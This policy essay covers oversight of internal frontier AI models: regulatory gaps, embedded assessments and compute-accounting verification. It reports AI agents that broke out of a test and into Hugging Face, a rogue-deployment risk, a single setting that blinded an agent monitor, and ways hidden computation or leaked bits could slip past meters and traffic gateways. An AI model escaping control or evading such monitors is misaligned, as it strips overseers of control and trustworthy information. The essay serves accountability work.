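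The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test and involved an unreleased model, which has made it urgent to settle whether the EU AI Act covers such incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, relaying reporting by Euronews, reports that experts consider the Act inapplicable to them. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. The Act's exclusion for testing does not extend to tests in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether a test that was supposed to stay isolated becomes a real-world test when the model gets out.

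Even if the official is right, that argument would bring such a test under the Act only after something had gone wrong. The AI Office could investigate the escape, but it might have had no basis for demanding better isolation beforehand. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

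### A model used for six months and then shelved

Suppose a large developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. From January to June 2027, its staff in California, New York and the EU use the model only to write the developer's own code, and then the developer shelves it. The developer has signed the EU Code of Practice, and it is subject to SB 53 because it has also trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

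In California, the developer must file quarterly summaries concerning internal use of its "frontier models", but they need not mention this model, which has used only 30% of the compute that would make it one. The duty to report critical safety incidents is also limited to frontier models. No transparency report is due either, because no third party gained access to the model. New York's provisions are so similar that the result should be the same there. The state would learn from the developer's registration that the company exists, but would still not know about the model.

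The model is at three times the EU threshold. If Apollo Research is right that EU rules can cover an internal model, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the model's risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The research exemption does not apply, because writing code for a commercial developer is not purely scientific. The developer may also owe a Model Report. Kwon and Casper assume that an internal model does not require one, but if recital 97 treats the model as placed on the market, the Code probably should too. If the opposing reading is right, the developer owes none of this and the AI Office may never learn of the model. The result would also change if the staff and everyone who used the output were outside the EU, because even Apollo Research's reading requires some connection to the EU.

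Illinois's audits would begin after the company had shelved the model. SB 813 and AB 1405, in their 2025 versions, would not have required the developer to show the model to anyone, and the White House Accord creates no legal duty. The proposed US federal act would not cover the model either, since its threshold is also 10^26 FLOP. The developer could therefore comply with every American instrument and still have zero coverage of this model.

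With ten times more compute, the model would have fallen under California's and New York's rules. The developer would have had to send each state about two summaries during the six months, but neither state could have checked them against the underlying test results. A FLOP threshold also becomes less useful over time because developers need less and less compute to reach a given level of ability.

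### Three gaps, and what later laws have done about them

Kwon and Casper published their analysis in January 2026, after California and New York had passed their laws but before the European Commission could enforce the EU's. They identify three gaps: ambiguity about scope, assessments that capture only one point in time, and regulators' lack of information.

The EU has since amended the Act through the AI Omnibus, which postpones the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and bans certain sexually explicit systems from December 2026. The amendments did not settle whether the Act covers internal models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, October 2026) reported that lawyers still contested the Act's reach. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a system does, such as doing work the company relies on or accessing sensitive infrastructure,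 regardless of what the company calls the system. This would fit the risk better than a compute threshold, but regulators would have to rely on the developer's description of the work. A limit on the total compute used to run a model would be easier to verify, but it might catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

A one-time assessment of an internal model soon goes out of date, so much depends on what triggers a new one. The Code and the California and New York laws all let the company decide which changes matter. The Code requires a new assessment when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that changes such as fine-tuning or new tools have "materially undermined" its safety case. California and New York let the developer set its own criteria for when a modified model requires new disclosures.

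A company could apply such a rule honestly and still miss a large change. Suppose it reassesses a model only after an improvement of more than 5% on some test, and each weekly update raises the score by 2%. No single update exceeds the limit, but after 12 weeks the score has risen by about 27% (1.02^12 ≈ 1.27). If the company compared each version with the last one it had assessed, it would exceed the limit in the third week, when the total gain is just over 6%. Regulators could reduce the problem by specifying which version the company must use as its baseline, but a single test score would still not reflect new tools and new uses.

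Illinois's audits would be less frequent than California's quarterly summaries, but an auditor could review the whole year, including any models shelved in that time, if the developer had kept good records. Kwon and Casper propose a more direct remedy, in which developers continuously log changes to a model and give regulators access to the logs. This would cost developers more and require regulators who can interpret the logs.

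The lack of information is the hardest gap to close, because a regulator often needs information to establish its right to demand more. For example, it might have to know how much compute a model used before it can show that the law applies. New York's registration solves part of this problem by identifying developers. The EU's notification duty could go further and reveal individual models, but only if it applies before release, so ambiguity about its scope can leave the AI Office unaware that a model exists.

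Incident reporting requirements reveal some hidden activity, but they cover failures and provide little information about ordinary use. Their definitions of a reportable incident also differ. In California, a critical safety incident involves a death or injury from loss of control or from stolen weights, a catastrophic risk that has come about, or a model that deceptively subverts its developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke deception. A break-in at another company that injures no one might therefore not be reportable. The EU Code has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories must report within five days.

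Reporting deadlines also help only once a developer knows what happened. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, and New York will give them 72 hours. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to recognize the incident, so under a 15-day limit it could have reported more than two months after the event and still met the deadline.

### Enforcement so far

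The EU first learned of the 2026 break-ins from the developers. Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reported that a Commission spokesman praised "good collaboration" with OpenAI on 23 July.

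The Commission took a harder line once its powers took effect, and in late August the AI Office sent providers its first requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, and *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) to 29 August. In one set, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Because the monitoring questions concerned models on the market, a developer could answer them honestly and completely without mentioning an internal model.

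The legal force of these requests is unclear. Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, under the rules for AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. If the Commission requests information by formal decision, it can also fine the company for an incomplete answer. The AI Office has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their hacking incidents. Hardwareluxx notes that the type of request is not public and that the Commission has not found any breach or imposed a penalty.

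A Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report about RubyGems, a code-hosting platform its agents had used to communicate before the Hugging Face attack, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office already knew about the case and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it, so the missing report does not prove a violation.

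In September, the same spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" AI models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would achieve little against a model that only its developer uses. Direct testing may be more useful, and the Commission is building its own secure environments to test advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But the Commission will need the developers' cooperation. In July, it was still negotiating with Anthropic over how to test Mythos, although the EU's cybersecurity agency already had permission to analyse the model.

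California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September 2026, then sued the company on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. These older laws have no compute threshold and apply whether or not a model has been released, so they could be useful against dangerous testing. However, they do not require developers to report on it regularly.

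California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. According to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Attorney General Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and said it would continue to work with the Attorney General.

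Much of the dispute is over whether OpenAI's disclosures were complete. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says it received mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. These are one party's allegations, and the figure may include minor events. If they are accurate, the state did not get a full list of the incidents OpenAI had already identified, even with a subpoena. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

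## What outside assessors inside AI companies can examine

In an embedded assessment, a developer gives independent evaluators access to its internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its own offices. The evaluators can search records and question staff directly. By contrast, California says it could not obtain a full list of OpenAI's known incidents, even with a subpoena. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) argues that evaluators should see as much as the employees who do similar work, such as the developer's own risk assessors.

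Most outside evaluators have had less access. They typically test a model through an interface that only lets them send requests and read answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that they often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Others review what a developer has written about itself. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, used internal documents, written answers and staff interviews for a review of this kind at Anthropic in October 2025.

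Outside assessors can find weak arguments by reviewing a developer's documents. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on evidence from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report, but the reviewers still started from Anthropic's account of itself.

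In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of its system for monitoring internal AI agents. The assessor found that changing a single setting could make the system misclassify an agent's activity, so the monitors would probably miss it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Someone who tested only the model could not have found it, because the fault was in the software around the model. Charnock and colleagues consider this the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI developer's internal systems.

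### From agreement to report

A paper published by the research institute GovAI in September 2026 divides the design of an assessment into seven questions: what the evaluators may examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms govern the work, what they publish, and where they can take a serious concern.

The developer and the assessors settle most of this in an agreement before the work begins. Clear terms make it harder for the developer to restrict access later, when the assessors may have found something unwelcome. The agreement should also include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. To protect their independence, assessors should disclose conflicts of interest, keep editorial control of their report and refuse any payment that depends on the findings. METR takes no payment for its risk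 assessments, although developers give it access to their models and free use of them.

The scope of the agreement limits coverage, because even an excellent assessor won't examine what it leaves out. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors examine at least three things: whether the developer's monitoring would catch harmful acts by internal agents, whether its security controls contain those agents, and whether its models behave as intended throughout training and use. They suggest that assessors could later check other matters, such as how well a developer protects its model weights or whether it keeps a promise to slow development.

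Assessors can test systems, read documents and talk to staff, and each source can correct the others. For example, a policy may require staff to review every alert, while the logs show that they review half and an engineer can explain why. But live tests can disrupt real work or set off false alarms. Developers may hesitate to share documents because a court could later order their disclosure, as one did with a consultant's report on Capital One's data breach. Employees may censor themselves in front of an assessor or move a sensitive discussion to a channel the assessor can't see.

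METR's proposals of 14 October 2026 address some of these problems by asking developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. An employee who knows of an undeclared project is more likely to mention it if no manager is in the room. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR wants independent experimenters to have much the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

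A visit of fixed length is easy to plan, but it may end before the assessors have answered their questions. If the developer decides when to invite them, it may do so when it expects a favourable result. A regular schedule avoids this but gives the developer time to prepare. Visits after a serious incident or a major change depend on the developer to report it. Unannounced visits are harder to organise because assessors need vetting and secure equipment. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a continuous presence, with targeted investigations when something goes wrong. There are precedents in other industries, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of stationing at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant.

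There can be more evidence than a small team can read. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, expected to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six. Even then, they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, spending roughly $400,000 on model use. They acknowledged that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". According to Mother Jones, one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

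Before publication, the developer checks the draft for factual errors and asks for redactions. Charnock and colleagues would let the developer remove sensitive information but not merely unfavourable findings, and would have the assessors state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. They recommend a detailed public report at least every quarter, since a bare statement that an assessment took place could mislead readers into thinking all was well. Some agreements may contain an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings, which makes developers easier to recruit but removes the reports that matter most.

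Assessors also need somewhere to take a serious concern if the developer does nothing about it. Under the GovAI proposal, they would go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body. In exceptional cases, a government body could receive a largely unredacted report. The public account of METR's March pilot describes no such procedure, although Anthropic fixed one fault within 24 hours of learning about it.

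### The arrangements made in 2026

METR applied some of these ideas in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies rather than particular releases, so it could include models that the public might never use.

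METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could make one that was very hard to stop. These conclusions apply only to February and March, and METR expected the danger to grow substantially in the following months.

Any of the four companies could have left the process without public notice before approving the use of its information. Readers therefore can't tell from the list of participants whether another company started and dropped out. METR writes that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

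Later arrangements gave some assessors more access and stronger publication rights, but their terms vary widely.

| Assessment | Team and time | Models and runs in scope | Limits on information and staff contact | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | 16 February to 16 March | Most capable internal models of four developers | Developers answered METR's questionnaire | No veto over the report, but developers could redact non-public information or leave silently |
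| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Three people, six days on site | Agents in the Hugging Face incident, through about 1,300 transcripts | No queries to the model involved, no direct access to infrastructure data | OpenAI could redact non-public information beyond an agreed description of scope and terms |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October | Released and unreleased models, with training and compute data | Interviews with researchers | METR could publish overall conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
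| Anthropic's first tier, including SecureBio | Early-stage partnership | SecureBio reviews the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Narrow investigations with limited access | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Anthropic's second tier | Still in development | More information than in the first tier | Less access than employees have | No approval needed, and assessors can publicly challenge redactions |
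| Anthropic's third tier, METR | Six people, ongoing | Internal systems, roughly as open as to Anthropic's risk assessors | Restrictions on customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture; staff may share as with colleagues | No veto, and METR can publicly challenge narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints | OpenAI can withhold material and approves staff contacts | Two reports; no redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable |
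| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, agreed on 16 November | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the largest reinforcement learning run | Access and resources as agreed with OpenAI | Less expansive in scope than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Agreed on 16 November | OpenAI's alignment evaluations after training | Only pre-approved models, documents and researchers | OpenAI expects reports from this phase |
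| Goodfire at OpenAI | Agreed on 16 November | Model internals during training runs | "Deep access", which OpenAI has not defined precisely | Goodfire will publish, but its primary audience is OpenAI's researchers |

News reports differ on whether Anthropic bars METR from seeing certain information or only from publishing it. CNA reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. An earlier CNA story, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describe these as grounds for redaction. METR can take the architecture into account in its conclusions without publishing it, but only if it is allowed to see it. Otherwise, METR can't examine that part of the system.

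OpenAI's agreements divide the assessment work among four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that some of them may see material including source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints. Apollo Research can also examine records of how staff intervened in training. These records are much of what Apollo requested when it argued that testing a final model would not be enough.

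Apollo's agreement also lists four claims for it to assess, which thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes from OpenAI's announcement: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim is the hardest to establish because it covers every internal use. Apollo could disprove it with a single transcript, but to confirm it, Apollo would need good evidence about all the uses it did not examine.

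### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

In its most detailed published work inside a developer, METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI development. It worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work was separate from the company's new embedded evaluators, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

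The evidence included much more than a customer could see. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report, lists measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the compute used in different areas, test results for internal models, forecasts for future models, and interviews with staff.

METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's own index of test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's estimate is less certain partly because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the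 real improvement.

METR said its figure for the acceleration was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had previously reported because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names three recent ones, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training runs ended between July and October.

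The step from 1.7 to 1.9 is small, and both figures are within the confidence interval, but the internal models may matter more for the shape of the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that someone who saw only public models could attribute the improvement to a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend.

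METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that estimate. In informal polls, employees put their productivity at up to 12 times what it would have been without AI. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because employees had given them little thought and faster individual work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. An assessor relying only on interviews might have reached a much more dramatic conclusion.

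The assessment also let METR check a public statement against private evidence, which an outsider with only the public report could not have done. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report with other internal data and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

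The findings may also bear on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules the company has set for itself, which include a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. METR's Ajeya Cotra, describing her colleagues' work, said that in her reading Anthropic had already crossed it. Hers is an informed reading of the report, but METR set out to measure acceleration, not to rule on compliance. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

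Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say which kinds of evidence had informed its conclusions and where redactions mattered, but readers could not examine the evidence. METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. Full disclosure would not have settled everything either, since researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the material. For example, METR reported no sign of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and had little confidence in that conclusion.

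McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying. That is a reasonable argument for keeping some details from the public. Anthropic did not use it to justify keeping details from METR, and it would be much weaker for that purpose.

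### Criticism of the terms, and the companies' replies

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", but critics say the November agreements fall well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

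A simple calculation shows why it matters who chooses the interviewees. Suppose 30 of a developer's 3,000 employees know about an undeclared training run, and all of them would mention it if an assessor asked. If the assessor interviews 20 employees at random, the chance of reaching at least one of the 30 is about 18%:

1 − (1 − 30/3,000)^20 ≈ 0.18

A developer that draws up the list can reduce that chance to zero. The chance may be much higher than 18% if the assessor can read internal chat or receive unsolicited messages in confidence, because people who know something can come forward or leave traces.

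OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can ask OpenAI for a formal statement about something they learned informally. If OpenAI refuses to give Apollo one, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so that at least some omissions are visible.

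OpenAI's terms are much narrower than those others had already proposed or announced. The lack of a settled standard is a fair explanation for a cautious start, but it doesn't explain so large a difference. GovAI published its recommendations in September, METR followed with proposals in October, and Anthropic announced its terms for METR a month before OpenAI's agreements. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR's own proposal for an alignment assessment.

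Trade secrets are a harder problem because the same information may be valuable to a rival and necessary for judging a risk. CNA reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open as negotiations continued. Developers can limit leaks without denying access by logging what assessors open on company laptops and asking them to wait before taking a job with a competitor. Charnock and colleagues point out that with strict enough rules, an assessor may pose less risk of a leak than an employee, who may be free to join a rival immediately.

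Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell noted that those banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of experience.

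If six outside assessors each read 50 transcripts a day for 85 working days, they would read 25,500, a tiny fraction of the billions of runs in OpenAI's own review. So they would have to depend largely on automated searches.

Independence is also a concern because developers choose their assessors, who need to stay on good terms with them. METR acknowledged in the Frontier Risk Report that its need for good working relationships had influenced the terms of the pilot and some of its judgement calls. It had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stood by its conclusions, and its later criticism of Anthropic's August report suggests that it will contradict a developer that gives it access. However, a developer that disliked such criticism could choose a different assessor next time.

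### Why employee-like access cannot show completeness

An assessor with an employee's access has at best an employee's view of the company, which can be narrow. OpenAI's own staff took nine days to establish that the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Developers also restrict sensitive projects to the people who work on them, and the usual precautions for assessors limit what they can see too. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers can give assessors only the access they need and keep them physically apart from unrelated operations. These precautions are sensible, but an assessor can't confirm that an operation is unrelated without seeing it.

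Placing outside assessors inside an AI company is very useful for checking whether the developer has described a declared training run accurately and whether that run followed the rules. Assessors can also discover undeclared work on known clusters if they can examine the scheduling records or happen to meet someone involved. But an assessor at headquarters may have no way to detect a cluster that a subsidiary rents under another name and that does not appear in the company's internal systems.

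Outside assessors depend on what the developer provides. In its work at Anthropic, for example, METR reported the unreleased models under codenames that Anthropic had shared with it. There is no evidence that Anthropic left out any models, and METR had some chance of noticing a discrepancy through the compute data and interviews.

The records a developer hands over may also have gaps. METR and Redwood Research estimated that the transcripts of the Hugging Face incident lacked about 10% of the agents' activity, because some virtual machines had restarted or shut down early. They also asked OpenAI for a fuller set of transcripts after noticing limitations in the first. Such follow-up requests are useful, but an assessor can ask for missing material only after something reveals that it is missing.

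Redactions are a separate issue because they hide from the public something the assessor has seen. A report with no redactions could still omit an entire training run that the assessor never saw.

Assessments also leave uncertainty because they cover a limited period. METR and Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's monitoring, for example, covers the system only up to a cut-off date, and the reviewers did not verify the fixes. A continuous presence would reduce such gaps and make concealment harder, because a developer would have to keep deceiving people who know its systems well. Private interviews and whistleblower protection would also make concealment harder. These measures make assessors more likely to discover undeclared activity, but they cannot establish that none remains.

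To detect undeclared activity, an assessor would need a total that does not depend on the developer's list of projects, such as the amount of computation its chips could have performed. Comparing that total with the declared work could reveal unaccounted-for activity, even if no employee had mentioned it. Developers' internal records may not yet be good enough for this. METR found that developers vary in how thoroughly they track their own use of compute, so even an assessor with full access to these records might not find a complete account.

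## Accounting for all computation in a declared data centre

Compute accounting compares the work that a data centre's chips could have done with the work the developer declared. It works only for data centres the Verifier knows about, since the Verifier can't count the chips in any others.

Yonadav Shavit proposed an early version of this kind of accounting in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a detailed record of each training run. Inspectors would collect snapshots from a sample of chips and check whether each snapshot matched a point in a declared run. A snapshot that matched nothing would indicate an undeclared run. Shavit also wanted authorities to track the supply of chips, because a developer could otherwise avoid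 the system by acquiring chips that inspectors didn't know about.

This check can reveal what a developer left out of its declarations because inspectors sample from the chips themselves. But they would have to trust firmware on hardware that the developer controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the necessary protections, such as tamper-resistant ways of reading a chip's activity, do not yet exist. Many later proposals therefore look for evidence that the developer cannot falsify through its chips.

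### Chips, time and speed

The basic calculation is a balance:

possible computation = number of chips × time × speed per chip

unexplained remainder = possible computation − declared computation

Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. Nvidia lists the chip's peak speed as 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI. At that speed, the data centre could do about 8.1 × 10^24 operations. If the developer declares 3.4 × 10^24, or 42% of that, the remainder is 4.7 × 10^24, almost half the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk.

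A large remainder is not evidence of hidden work, because chips stand idle, wait for data, break down and rarely reach their published speed. In tests by Kimpson and colleagues, an A100 doing plain matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI, reached only 247 trillion operations per second. At that speed the remainder falls to 3.0 × 10^24 operations. But the A100's published peak doubles for 8-bit numbers, so hidden work in that format could reach 9.4 × 10^24 operations in the same spare time. The Verifier's estimate therefore varies threefold with its assumptions about speed and format, even before accounting for idle time.

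The accounting also relies on the developer's own declarations. The developer could hide undeclared computation by overstating its declared work, or by claiming that a job took longer because it used the chips inefficiently. To judge such a claim, the Verifier needs an independent estimate of how fast the job should have run. Baker and colleagues list this estimate among the unsolved research problems.

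### Re-running a sample of the declared work

Re-execution tests whether the declared work took place. The Verifier picks a short stretch of a declared job at random, and the developer supplies the code, the data, and the weights from the start and end of that stretch. A separate cluster repeats the computation and compares its result with the one the developer reported. Because the developer can't predict which stretch the Verifier will choose, it has to keep the whole record accurate. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides physically secure this cluster, so that the Verifier can trust the result and the developer's data stays confidential.

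The same computation doesn't always give the same answer, because computers round numbers and chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. The Verifier must either tolerate small differences, which could let small false claims go undetected, or reproduce the original conditions exactly. Exact reproduction is becoming more practical. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* notes that many fast systems already give identical results on the same hardware with the same settings, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software in April 2026 that does this for a large commercial model. The developer would also have to log details such as which requests the chips processed together.

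A successful re-run shows that the declared computation gives the declared result. A developer might still have designed the code and data to pass the test, and Baker and colleagues consider detecting this another open problem. Re-execution also samples only declared work, so by itself it cannot detect an undeclared run in the same building.

### Fingerprinting the traffic

A Verifier can sample all activity in a data centre, declared or not, through the traffic that enters and leaves it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published in June 2026, proposes a gateway on every data link between the data centre and the outside world. The gateway computes a hash of each batch of traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. The Verifier receives only the hashes and their arrival times, while the developer stores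 the original traffic.

Later, the Verifier picks some hashes and demands the data behind them. The developer can't substitute other data, because its hash would not match. A secure cluster then re-runs the declared work and checks whether it produces the same traffic. If a fraction p of the records is false and the Verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

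1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is in total. That chance falls to about 0.3% if only one record in a million is false.

The design's main advantage is that the two sides don't have to agree on a processor they both trust. Each side supplies its own devices. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, give each side a copy of what the other's devices send. The developer can confirm that only hashes reach the Verifier, and the Verifier can confirm that nobody has altered them. The gateway also standardises the timing and labels of the traffic so that neither side can use them to send hidden messages.

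The gateway is meant to keep the results of hidden work from leaving the data centre, but it does not prevent the work itself. Some information could still leak through small variations in a model's answers that a re-run would have to tolerate. For a data centre with 200,000 chips at full capacity, the paper estimates this leak at up to 40 megabits per second, enough to carry out a very large model in under three days. Exact re-execution could reduce the leak to almost nothing. However, the result of a hidden experiment might be as short as "it worked", and the paper accepts that trying to block every bit is probably futile.

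The scheme also fails if the data centre has any other connection to the outside, so someone has to watch the building. Nobody has built the device yet. A simulation in ordinary software handled about 39 megabits per second, but a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. The paper cites existing network equipment that already does similar work at full speed, and estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

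| Method | Inputs | Output | What the Verifier must trust | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots | Snapshots from sampled chips, training records | Snapshots that match no declared run | Chip firmware | The developer alters the firmware |
| Capacity balance | Chip count, time, speed, declared FLOP | An upper limit on undeclared work | The chip count and the declared total | Idle or slow chips look the same as hidden work |
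| Re-execution | Code, data and weights for a random stretch | A match or mismatch with the declared result | The cluster that repeats the work | It tests only declared work |
| Traffic fingerprints | Hashes of all traffic, stored originals | Traffic that declared work does not explain | Its own devices and control of the building | Work whose results stay inside, or are very short |

### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

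Every operation uses electricity, so the Verifier could roughly estimate how much computation took place by attaching a power meter to the supply cable, where the developer's software can't alter the reading. Kimpson and colleagues tested this idea on A100 chips and found that the energy for one operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format. The same energy reading could therefore correspond to operation counts that differ by a factor of up to 25.

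Suppose the Verifier can at least confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. The range then narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. A developer could do the declared work at the low end, let the Verifier assume the high end, and spend the difference on hidden operations, which cost as little as 0.51 picojoules each. If h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work takes up, the most hidden work the meter can't exclude, as a fraction of capacity, is the smaller of two limits:

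energy limit = h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

capacity limit = 2 × (1 − h)

The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the power a chip draws when it isn't computing. The factor of 2 accounts for the possibility that hidden work uses the faster 8-bit format. The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where both equal 1.16. At that point the meter can't rule out more hidden work than the chip could have done in total in 16-bit format.

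In the example of 10,000 chips, the declared work also took up 42% of capacity. If the result for one chip held for all of them, the meter would allow 9.4 × 10^24 hidden operations, the same number as the capacity balance. On these figures, a meter adds information only when the declared work takes up less than 42% of capacity. At 20%, for instance, it lowers the limit from 1.6 to about 0.69.

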